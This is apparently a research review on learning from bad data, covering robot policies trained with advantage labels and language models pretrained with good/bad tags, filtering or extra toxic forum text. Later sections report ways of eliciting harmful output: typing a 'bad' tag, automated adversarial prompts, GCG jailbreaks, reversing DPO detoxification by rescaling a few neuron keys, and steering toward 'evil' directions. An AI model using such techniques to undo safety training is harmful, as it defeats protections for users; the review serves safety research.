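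Having both a labeled and an unlabeled prediction allows a further step called guidance, which samples actions in proportion to

π(a|s) · [π(a|s,positive) / π(a|s)]^β

At β = 1, this is the policy with the positive label. If an action has a 20% probability without the label and 40% with it, β = 2 raises the probability to 64%. Amin and colleagues found that high values of β can produce overly aggressive motions. They used β = 1 by default and sometimes values from 1.5 to 2.5.

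The robot can then practice again with the improved policy. Each round of training starts from the original pretrained network and uses all the data collected so far for the task, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing drift.

Larchenko, who combined RECAP-style labels with reweighting in his garment-folding entry, favors such methods over ones that push a policy away from bad actions. Only a tiny fraction of possible motor commands are workable, so pushing away from a bad action will mostly produce a useless one. Labels and weights avoid this because they only select among actions the policy already produces, which is also why the corrections matter for coverage.

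### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested π∗0.6 on folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a wider range of laundry, making double espressos, and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. They measured its success rate and its throughput, the number of successes per hour. They mainly compared it with the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task.

Practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and on the diverse laundry task, which was scored on button-up shirts, and roughly halved failures. Throughput on box assembly also doubled, but only after a second round of practice. Throughput on T-shirts and shorts rose 50%, mostly because the robot got faster, since its success rate was already near the maximum. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the diverse laundry.

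These gains do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the final model was also trained on hundreds of additional runs (for espresso, 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections). A closer test, on T-shirts and shorts, used the same robot data for advantage-weighted regression, the exponential reweighting that Larchenko also uses. The resulting policy had a reasonable success rate but was much slower, and RECAP had by far the highest throughput. Amin and colleagues argue that reweighting effectively discards much of the data. However, the reweighted policy started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so part of the gap may come from pretraining.

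They also tried to remove one fault, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97% of the time under a strict criterion. The main text attributes this to practice without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is hard to know how much the robot learned from its own failures.

Amin and colleagues do not report what share of the practice attempts failed, and the share of negative labels is a poor estimate of it. For T-shirts and shorts, they set a stricter cutoff that counted only about 10% of the data as positive, even though the robot usually succeeded. Most of the actions labeled negative there must have come from successful but slow attempts, so 90% of a dataset can be labeled negative even when few attempts failed.

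### Tests by other groups

Several groups adopted the recipe in 2026. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses it for humanoid robots in shops, and *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) uses it with guidance for work at a desk. *SOP* (2026) trained one policy on several tasks and compared it with separate RECAP policies. Both approaches succeeded 75% of the time at restocking a freezer. With an open cooler, the shared policy succeeded 80% of the time and the separate policy 86%.

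The largest comparison is less favorable. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained policies on five tabletop tasks with up to 96 robots and compared RECAP with a new method called FERT. FERT imitates only successful runs. When a run fails, FERT takes about three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, searches the successful runs for similar stretches, and trains on those more often.

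Both methods started from the same policy, already trained on demonstrations and corrections. The table gives success rates over 120 trials per policy, on two robots that were not used to collect training data.

| Task | Failed runs in RECAP's data | Starting policy | RECAP | FERT, largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 17% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 30% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
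| Charging a phone | 14% | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 24% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 6% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

RECAP did worse than FERT on all five tasks, and worse than its own starting policy on two. Those two declines amount to four or five trials out of 120, which could be chance. The 28-trial gap between RECAP and FERT on phone packing is too large to be chance.

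But this was a reduced version of RECAP. It had one round of practice, a small value network for each task, and a starting policy that had never seen advantage labels. Human corrections made up 40% to 75% of the frames in the older part of its data, and all of them counted as good whatever their estimated advantage. It also had much less data. For phone packing, RECAP trained on 1,436 runs, while the 96 robots produced 9,834 episodes during FERT's training. With only eight robots, FERT scored 70.8% on that task, slightly below RECAP.

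FERT uses failed runs to choose which successful runs to train on. With 16 robots, this raised its phone-packing score from 79.2% to 86.7%. A version that sampled all the successful runs equally fell to 64.2%, so filtering out the failures was harmful by itself.

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses failures in another way. During training, the policy receives a number between 0 and 1 with each action. Successful runs and successful corrections get 1, and the mistakes that led to a correction get 0. For a run that simply failed, the number is the estimated progress multiplied by (1 − t/T)³, where t/T is the fraction of the run that has elapsed. If estimated progress is 0.8, the number falls from 0.8 at the start to 0.1 halfway through. The policy can therefore learn from a good approach that ended in a bad grasp. When the policy is deployed, the number is always 1.

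The experiment compared several ways of using imperfect data to teach a two-armed robot to fold a towel. In half of the trials, a person disturbed the robot or the towel. Every method except the first used the same enlarged dataset. It contained 200 demonstrations, about 200 runs that went wrong before an operator rescued them, and some failed runs. At least half of the runs therefore contained a mistake, although the share of bad actions was lower. Each figure comes from ten trials.

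| Training | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| Cloning everything, without labels | 20% | 20% |
| Reweighting by estimated progress | 50% | 20% |
| Conditioning on the 0-to-1 label | 70% | 70% |

The second and fourth rows share their data, starting point and training budget, so comparing them is a cleaner test of labels than anything in Amin and colleagues' paper. A gap of five successes in ten trials is large, but with so few trials, much of it could be due to chance.

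Conditioning did worse than filtering when rescued runs were scarce. With 50 rescued runs per task, Liufu and colleagues first trained a filtered policy on demonstrations and the corrective parts of those runs, leaving out the mistakes. Across four tasks, it succeeded in 42.5% of undisturbed trials and 37.5% of disturbed ones. Further training on the complete runs with labels lowered these figures to 40% and 30%. They attribute the drop to having too few examples of failure and recovery to model reliably. They report no filtered policy trained on the enlarged dataset, so it is unclear whether filtering would have matched conditioning there.

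Liufu and colleagues also compared their method, RePO-VLA, with RECAP on towel folding and water pouring, using the same base model and 100 rescued runs for each. RECAP succeeded in 75% of undisturbed trials and 60% of disturbed ones, compared with 70% and 65% for RePO-VLA. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so each difference is a single trial, and they do not claim that either method is better. The comparison covered only RECAP's training on a fixed dataset, without repeated practice.

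### Asking for the bad actions

A policy trained with both labels can also be given the bad one, which Liufu and colleagues tried on the towel task. The robot succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with the label set to 1 and in 14 of 30 with it set to 0. The bad label may not have made the robot fail more reliably because even a run that ends in a dropped towel consists largely of competent movement. The network may also partly ignore the label, as the decision transformer ignored excessive requests.

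Amin and colleagues report no such test for π∗0.6. With their usual cutoff, the model trains on more practice data with the negative label than with the positive one. If given the negative label when folding T-shirts and shorts, it would presumably fold slowly, because the label mostly marks slow folding there. If the label marked deliberate harm instead, the same training would teach the policy to cause harm on request.

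Larchenko's version has a label only for good actions. The network trains without the label on actions with a negative advantage and on 10% to 50% of the good actions, depending on how good they were. Users therefore can't request bad actions with a label, but omitting the good label still produces a policy biased toward them.

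## Language models pretrained on text tagged as good or bad

RECAP's labels have a close counterpart in text. A developer can put a "good" or "bad" tag before every sentence in a pretraining corpus, train on all of it, and then start each output with the good tag. Later work builds on the version of this idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Researchers had already put control codes at the start of documents, and decision transformers condition on scores in much the same way. Korbak and colleagues instead tagged single sentences, which they found worked much better than tagging whole documents, and they compared tagging with filtering and reweighting on the same data.

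They intervened during pretraining because large models tend to retain what they learn at that stage, so later fine-tuning may not remove it. They kept the bad text because filtering it all out can harm a model's capabilities, and good data is already scarce. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes three increasingly strict toxicity filters that left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents in C4, a large web corpus.

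### Five training objectives

Each method starts from a score R for every segment (a sentence of prose or a line of code). R is at most 0 and is lower for worse segments. Let x_i be the i-th segment of a document and x_<i everything before it. Training maximizes one of the quantities below, summed over all documents.

Plain imitation is behavior cloning applied to text:

Σ log π(x_i | x_<i)

Filtering uses the same sum for documents whose average R exceeds a threshold t, and counts the others as 0. Korbak and colleagues kept the number of training tokens fixed, so with filtering, the models trained on the remaining documents more than once.

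Conditional training puts a tag c_i before each segment, "good" if R(x_i) is at least t and "bad" otherwise:

Σ log π(c_i, x_i | c_<i, x_<i)

The tags are ordinary tokens, so the network learns to predict them too. It could therefore produce a "bad" tag halfway through an answer and continue with text to match. To prevent this, the researchers supplied "good" at the start of each prose sample and set the probability of both tags to zero afterward. They also left about 1% of sentences untagged in training, which slightly improved capability.

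Unlikelihood training imitates the good segments and pushes down the probability of every token in the bad ones:

Σ_good log π(x_i | x_<i) + α · Σ_bad Σ_tokens log(1 − π(token | text before it))

The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is −0.01 for a token with a probability of 1% and −2.3 for one with a probability of 90%, so the penalty falls mainly on tokens to which the network assigns a high probability. In an insulting sentence, many of those will be harmless words such as "the".

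Reward-weighted regression keeps every segment but shrinks the weight of bad ones:

Σ log π(x_i | x_<i) · exp(R(x_i)/β)

A smaller β makes the weighting harsher. Korbak and colleagues also tried advantage-weighted regression, which uses an advantage in place of R.

### Small models and three kinds of bad text

All the models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, both tiny by current standards. The toxicity and personal information experiments used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. The Python style experiments used 1.5 million files from GitHub.

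Automatic tools supplied the scores. For toxicity, R is minus the probability of toxicity according to a classifier called Detoxify. For personal information, R is minus the number of items detected per character. The detector looks for names of people, places and organizations as well as items such as email addresses and phone numbers, so a sentence about Marie Curie in Paris would presumably count as a leak. For code, R is minus the number of violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide, per character, so a low score indicates sloppy code rather than harmful code.

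Toxic text was a small minority of this corpus. Korbak and colleagues give no figure, but *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) scored a corpus that includes much of the Pile and found only 4.14% of samples above 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Samples from Korbak and colleagues' plain imitator also had a mean toxicity of only 0.0141, and an imitator should be roughly as toxic as its data. The share of bad data was therefore far smaller than in the control experiments in which 99% of the runs were random.

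The share of text tagged "bad" was probably much larger. The paper lists the toxicity threshold as 0.00056, which only makes sense as a probability of toxicity, since R is never positive. A sentence with a 1-in-1,700 chance of being toxic would get the bad tag. So would text with a single detected piece of personal information, or code with a single Python style violation.

### How the objectives compared

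Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and scored them with the same tools. Conditional training reduced mean toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. However, if every sentence tagged "good" scored below 0.00056, a model that imitated those sentences perfectly should have scored even lower. Some of the remaining toxicity may come from imperfect learning, and some from the evaluation, which scored whole samples instead of single sentences.

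The measure of capability was the distance between each model's output distribution and that of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, or its relative Codex for code. Filtering was the best or second-best method at removing bad content on every task, and on Python style it beat conditional training, the method that uses tags. But on personal information and Python style, filtering also produced models further from the reference model than any other method did. Only conditional training offered one of the best tradeoffs between capability and removing bad content on all three tasks.

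This measure favors models trained by plain imitation, as GPT-3 was, so it's worth checking against task performance. On language tasks, conditional training matched plain imitation or came close. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working programs, only filtering matched plain imitation, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did no better than reweighting there. So for code, it isn't clear that filtering reduced capability more than conditional training did.

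Reweighting removed little bad content and reduced capability a lot. The weights may have been too mild to remove more. For toxicity, β was 1 and R lies between −1 and 0, so even the most toxic sentence possible got a weight of e⁻¹, or 37% of a clean sentence's weight. For personal information, β was 10, so a 100-character sentence containing one name, with R = −0.01, got a weight of 0.999, almost the same as a clean sentence's weight of 1. Korbak and colleagues chose these β values by tuning for both alignment and capability, so harsher weights may have been worse overall, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of strong reweighting.

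Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but only slightly affected the other two targets. The model trained this way to avoid toxicity also became bad at predicting the last word of a passage, perhaps because the training penalized so many ordinary words.

### Tags throughout training or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues compared tagging from the start with the usual practice of correcting a model after pretraining. They took models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training on untagged text and used tags for the rest. The mean score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the last 1.66 billion tokens, and 0.0023 with tags for the last 330 million. (The paper prints "3.3B tokens" instead of 330 million, apparently by mistake.) The gaps on toxicity were also large.

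The late-tag models were trained on less tagged text as well as getting it later, so this isn't purely a test of timing. Adding new tags to a trained network also disrupted it for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run. On the other hand, fine-tuning took up 10% or 50% of the training budget here, compared with between 0.1% and 1.6% in the contemporary examples the paper cites.

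### What remains under the bad tag

As with the robot policies' negative label, training still teaches the network to produce bad text after a "bad" tag. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their own toxic marker would make the model generate toxic text. Setting the tag's probability to zero stops the model from producing the tag, but anyone who can run the model on their own computer can still type it in.

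An attacker may be able to elicit bad output without using the bad tag. Korbak and colleagues had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts intended to provoke bad output. They scored each prompt by the target model's responses, showed InstructGPT four of the prompts, favoring the more effective ones, and asked for more. They repeated this for ten rounds. Models trained with tags always received the good tag before the hostile prompt. Average misbehavior rose from round to round under every training objective, with no clear plateau by the tenth.

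The tags still helped. After ten rounds, conditional training was up to ten times better than plain imitation on toxicity and personal information. On personal information, it took ten rounds to bring the fully tagged model to the level that a model with only late tags reached after one.

The results for the most effective single prompts are less reassuring. For toxicity, the worst prompt found for the plain imitator drew responses with a mean score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. But for personal information, the worst prompt scored 0.036 on the plain imitator and 0.058 on the tagged model. The tagged model's worst prompt was a list of five email addresses, and the good tag evidently didn't stop the model from continuing the pattern. Each figure depends on what one search happened to find, so the tagged model may not be worse on personal information.

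Korbak describes alignment in general as Bayesian inference, in which human preferences are evidence that updates a model of raw text. On this view, the weakness arises because the good tag and the prompt are both evidence about what kind of text comes next, and an attacker can make the prompt as long as the model will accept. Wolf and colleagues' theorem about prompts that bring out the bad part of a mixture relies on the same mechanism.

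### Toxicity scores and plain-English tags

Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA published two similar methods, MEDA and INST, in the same month as Korbak and colleagues. They split a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. MEDA puts a score in front of a sample, either "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5". INST uses a sentence instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

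INST tags 90% of the samples that score at least 0.5 and 90% of those that score below 0.1, and leaves the rest, about 65% of the corpus, unchanged. The bad marker appears on 3.7% of samples.

In the main test, the models generated 25 short continuations for each of about 100,000 opening phrases. The toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic. The table shows how much each method reduced this probability relative to plain imitation.

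| Method | Average over four setups, 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters | 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out samples above 0.5 | 17% | 19.6% |
| MEDA, with the non-toxic tag | 54% | not reported |
| INST, with the non-toxic tag | 61% | 69.5% |

The researchers replaced everything the filter removed with non-toxic text, so this was not a weak version of filtering. A stricter filter, which replaced 8% of the samples, did better than this one but worse than INST. Accuracy on standard language tasks barely changed under any of the methods.

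Most of INST's benefit depends on supplying the tag in the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues report that using the tag added 54 percentage points to the reduction, which implies that INST without it achieves a reduction of only about 7%. Filtering achieves more than that, and its benefit doesn't depend on how people prompt the model.

The tags also worked better when they were less precise. In one small model, MEDA's two-valued tags reduced toxicity probability by 36%, while exact scores such as 0.67 reduced it by only 7%. The network may have had too few examples of each exact score, and small differences between scores probably mean little.

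Google used tags of this kind to train PaLM 2, a commercial model it released in 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with tags on only a fraction of the pretraining data. But *Dolma* (2024), which surveys how developers document their data, notes that Google's report gives too little detail to reproduce the method.

### Tests on larger models

A web page's address can serve as a rough label, which avoids the work of scoring a huge corpus. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site name before each document and trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. They repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test with the same classifier and sampling settings. When the prompt was "en.wikipedia.org", toxic output was several times less likely than from a standard model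 with no prefix. Wikipedia supplied only about 0.26% of the documents, so a good label can work even when it covers very little of the corpus. However, the corpus had already been filtered for quality, so it was hardly dominated by bad text.

Gao and colleagues also tested models without a tag in the prompt. A model trained only on tagged documents averaged 50.3 across ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary pretraining. Dropping the tags for the last 10% of training raised the score to 56.7, and the Wikipedia prefix still reduced toxicity afterwards. Tagged pretraining therefore needn't reduce capability, as long as the model also trains on enough untagged text.

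Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the timing of these interventions on models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. They used rewritten text, refusals and a harm tag inserted at random points in harmful documents, all taken from *Safety Pretraining* (2025). When generating text, they kept ten candidate continuations and discarded the half most likely to be followed by the harm tag. The tag thus gave the model a way to detect harmful text, which a model trained on filtered data would lack.

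With this procedure, models that received the tags from the start were the safest, and remained so after further training on harmless mathematics problems. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding, in models nearly 14 times as large as theirs. With ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the tag, starting the interventions after 20% or 60% of pretraining generally worked better. Starting earlier also means training on more tagged and rewritten text, so the effects of timing and amount are again hard to separate, although more of this text did not consistently make models safer.

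The most ambitious extension addresses the problem that tags and hostile prompts reach the network through the same channel. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the next-token probability of an ordinary model as

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

where f is the kind of text, such as encyclopedia or forum. Whoever writes the prompt controls p(f | text). Supplying f directly removes that factor, but if f is just another token, later text can still work against it. Their 3-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, therefore receives f through a separate network that the text cannot alter. In place of one good-or-bad tag, it has 844 features describing the next stretch of text, which the researchers derived from the internal activations of another language model.

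The researchers steered MANCELLE-3B toward 50 concepts and then attacked it with added text meant to make the concept disappear. When another language model wrote the attacks, MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its original concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by an ordinary prompt, kept 26%. Pythia, an older model fine-tuned to obey steering instructions in its prompt, is a fairer comparison. It kept 85% against the attacks written by a language model, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated 21 of its 47 steered concepts, compared with 2 of 37 for MANCELLE-3B. Of two models with about 400 million parameters trained on the same data, the one with the separate channel also resisted attacks better than the one without it.

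This protects against people who can only write prompts. Attacks that wrote directly into the network's internals weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods. Labeling also requires a lot of computing power. Castillo and colleagues reused 54 billion tokens of labeled text about nine times, and estimate that labeling enough text for a single pass would take around half as much computing power as the pretraining itself. The experiment provides little evidence about learning from bad data, because the corpus was educational web text and the concepts were not specifically harmful. The features can steer toward a concept as well as away from it, so the channel would need protection if any feature represented harmful behavior.

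Another alternative to the bad tag is to use bad text as context but never train the model to imitate it. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) split each document into an opening and a continuation. A stronger model rewrites unsafe continuations and compares its rewrites with the originals and with attempts by the network being trained. Training then favors the version it judges best. The network therefore practices continuing unsafe openings safely, which it would have little chance to learn from a filtered corpus.

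For the safety experiments, Tan and colleagues selected documents for unsafe content, so bad text was far more common than in a normal corpus. Safety improved by 18.5% relative to standard pretraining when they continued pretraining an existing 1.4-billion-parameter model, and by 14.4% when they started from scratch. The existing model had already had ordinary pretraining on web text, so in that case the method could at best suppress what the model had learned.

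## Language models given more toxic forum text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that bad text can itself be useful in training, whereas developers who tag or rewrite such text tolerate it for the knowledge it contains. They added unlabeled posts from the forum 4chan to a clean web corpus, in shares from 0% to 25%. Models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic after pretraining but easier to detoxify.

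### Directions that overlap

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. To steer a model away from toxicity, an engineer finds the toxic direction and shifts the activations against it while the model generates text. But a network has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If v_toxic and v_other are two directions of length 1, a shift of c against the first also moves the activations by c · (v_toxic · v_other) against the second. Removing 10 units of toxicity therefore removes 8 units of the other concept if the dot product is 0.8, but only 2 if it is 0.2.

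Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap, in absolute value, with any other concept. They suggest that a concept that is rare in the training data shares its direction with more common ones, and that more examples make its direction more distinct. A developer could then suppress toxicity with less damage to everything else.

A toy experiment tested whether rarer features are more entangled, using tiny transformers trained on sequences from three cyclic random processes over the same four symbols. This gave 12 features to represent in four dimensions. If the directions were spread as evenly as possible, each feature's entanglement would be √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or 0.43. In the trained networks, the average was around 0.8. When one process supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled than average, and their entanglement fell toward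 the average as the process's share of the data increased. So rarity seems to make a feature more entangled, at least in a toy network. The experiment doesn't show that a very common feature becomes less entangled than the rest.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) offers some independent support from real models. For relations such as that between a country and its capital, how often the two names appear together in the pretraining data correlates strongly with how well a direction captures the relation.

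### One billion parameters and a forum

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, and the toxic text from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and raised the 4chan share in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models on each mixture with different random seeds. The total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, which implies that the largest 4chan share was nearer 22% than 25%. C4 contains some toxic text and 4chan contains some harmless text, so the 4chan share is not exactly the share of toxic text.

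In this design every model trains on all the clean data, but the models given 4chan text also train for longer. Li and colleagues therefore compared models at equal token counts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The clean model scored 31.2% and the model with 20% toxic data scored 32.8%. The forum text did no visible harm, but with scores this close to chance, the models had little ability to begin with.

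They then looked for toxicity inside the networks with probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained one probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. The probes learned to classify 8,960 statements from the Toxigen dataset that people had labeled as toxic or not. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one. More heads in the toxic-data model also reached high accuracy, which is more relevant than the average because steering acts on only the 30 heads chosen for it.

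*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that the toxicity direction rotates considerably from layer to layer, so no single direction describes it throughout a model and using many is sensible.

However, a probe measures how easily toxicity can be read from the activations, while the theory is about entanglement, or how much the toxicity direction overlaps with others. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy networks, so the claim that the forum text reduced it in Olmo-1B is an inference.

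### How well detoxification worked

The models continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of sentence openings designed to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API, the commercial classifier, scored the continuations from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text, so a rise indicates damage to the model's general ability. Each cell gives the result for the clean model, then for the model with 10% toxic data.

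| Treatment | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
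| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 / 37.62 | 28.00 / 25.78 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without treatment, the toxic-data model scored 49.50 on Toxigen against 41.40 for the clean one. Weak steering reversed the order, to 16.25 against 36.30, and strong steering brought the scores down to 2.63 and 19.82. (MEDA and INST, the tagging methods, scored 22.02 and 18.99 in the same comparison.)

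But strong steering raised the loss to 3.23 in the toxic-data model and only 2.88 in the clean one. On average, it reduced the probability of the correct next token to a little over half its unsteered value in the toxic-data model, and to about three quarters in the clean one. The same steering setting therefore did more damage to the toxic-data model, which is not what the theory seems to imply.

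The same steering setting may not affect two networks equally, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar loss. On Toxigen, the toxic-data model clearly offers the better tradeoff. It scored 8.19 under medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.82, at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the same two settings gave 14.28 for the toxic-data model and 13.33 for the clean one, so the toxic-data model no longer had an advantage, though it had a small one under weak steering. The probes were trained on Toxigen statements, and if the steering directions came from those probes, that may be why the benefit was so much larger on Toxigen.

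Prompting and preference training arguably provide better evidence, because neither relies on probes and both left the loss almost unchanged. A prompt asking for respectful text nearly halved the Real Toxicity Prompts score of the model trained with toxic data but had no effect on the clean model's score.

After supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, the toxic-data model was only 1.65 points better than the clean one on Toxigen. The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. After DPO, the gap was 11.4 points on Toxigen and 16.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts. The preference data were general-purpose, so DPO did little to detoxify the clean model. The gap may be larger after DPO because it also lowers the probability of rejected answers, and a model with a clearer representation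 of toxicity can generalize better from them.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also found an effect of pretraining that appeared mainly under preference training. Models that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining looked alike after supervised fine-tuning but diverged under DPO. The study compared ordinary web text with safety text, so it is not direct evidence about toxic data.

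Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which uses a model's weights to search for text that makes it comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 82% for the toxic-data model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two steered models is 15 prompts, which could be chance, and some attacks may have failed because strong steering damaged the model's writing.

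### Why more stopped helping at 10%

With steering, Toxigen scores fell as the 4chan share rose to 10% and increased beyond that, but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models and datasets of this size but do not establish the mechanism.

Weak steering removed 12% of the clean model's toxicity and 67% of the toxicity of the model with 10% forum text. If that fraction stops growing, as the benefit did in the toy experiment, any further rise in untreated toxicity will also raise the steered score. An untreated score of 55, for example, would become about 18 instead of 16. This possible explanation also fits the finding that the models kept getting better at classifying toxic statements as the share of forum text rose to 25%, since a model can apparently become better at recognizing toxicity and still be harder to keep from producing it.

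After preference training, the Toxigen score was lowest with 15% toxic forum text in the mixture, and the Real Toxicity Prompts score was lowest with 10%. The mixtures varied in steps of 5 percentage points and had two training runs each, so the best share could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

Toxic text never made up more than a quarter of the training data, and the benefit was already shrinking before it reached that share. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect good results from a corpus that is mostly toxic. It also used very little data by current standards. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 750 times as many tokens as the clean Olmo-1B, and even a very small share of toxic text in a corpus that size could be enough for a model to form a usable direction.

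In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as "evil" and "humorous" from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The "evil" direction became usable within the first 0.22% of ordinary pretraining and reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens. Humor, which they consider rarer and harder to learn, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. This order supports the idea that frequency matters, but it also suggests that a larger model may not need any extra bad text to learn a trait like "evil".

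All the toxicity scores come from Perspective API, so a model could score well by avoiding the insults this classifier detects while remaining hostile in subtler ways. A second classifier or human raters would help rule this out.

### Toxic mechanisms that remain after training

Li and colleagues took their idea partly from evidence that preference training doesn't erase toxicity. They reasoned that if the mechanism behind toxicity will survive anyway, it might be better to make it easy to identify. The evidence comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters.

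Part of each layer in such a model adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the activations x:

Σ m_i · v_i, where m_i = σ(k_i · x)

Here σ is a function that stays near zero unless its input is large enough, so each k_i determines when the vector v_i switches on. Lee and colleagues found vectors v_i that promote insults and obscenities. They trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations, which reduced its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

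DPO left the toxic vectors practically unchanged. It made tiny changes throughout the network that together shifted x away from the regions where those vectors switch on. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven of the k_i by 10, which made the toxic vectors switch on more easily. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text did not get worse.

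Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account, using a different toxicity classifier and four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They set the activations of the 256 most toxic vectors in each original model to their post-DPO levels and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest came from small activation shifts across all the vectors in these layers, with slightly more shifts reducing toxicity than increasing it. The stored vectors themselves again hardly changed. DPO therefore appears to suppress toxicity without removing it in larger models too, but reversing this may take more than seven edits.

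Anyone who holds the weights of a model trained on extra 4chan text can probably undo its detoxification. Steering is even easier to undo because it isn't stored in the weights. Switching it off returns the model's Toxigen score to 49.50, which is worse than that of a model trained without the forum text.

Li and colleagues subtracted the toxic direction but did not try adding it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues raised "evil" behavior in the fully post-trained OLMo-3-7B by adding directions taken from early in pretraining. A cleaner direction would presumably make both adding and subtracting more effective. Li and colleagues also did not test whether benign fine-tuning brings the toxicity back, which matters for any model that customers can train further.

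### Related results since 2025

No published study appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment, successfully or otherwise, but several bear on parts of it.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) concerns models that receive no detoxification. Deleting the toxic sentences, 3.39% of a small corpus, significantly reduced the model's bias, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce it as much. This fits Li and colleagues' results for untreated models and is a reason to filter if nobody will steer or fine-tune the model afterward.

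*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes its findings as consistent with a benefit from toxic text. Sam and colleagues found that, before any post-training, the models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling. But the other models in their comparison saw refusals and rewritten versions of harmful documents instead of raw toxic text, so their advantage may come from the good examples. The earlier this material entered training, the better a probe could separate safe from harmful text, even though a later start generally gave safer output under ordinary sampling.

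Steering may also be a weak remedy. Castillo and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which steering did poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' case therefore depends more on their results for prompting and DPO than on their more dramatic results for steering.

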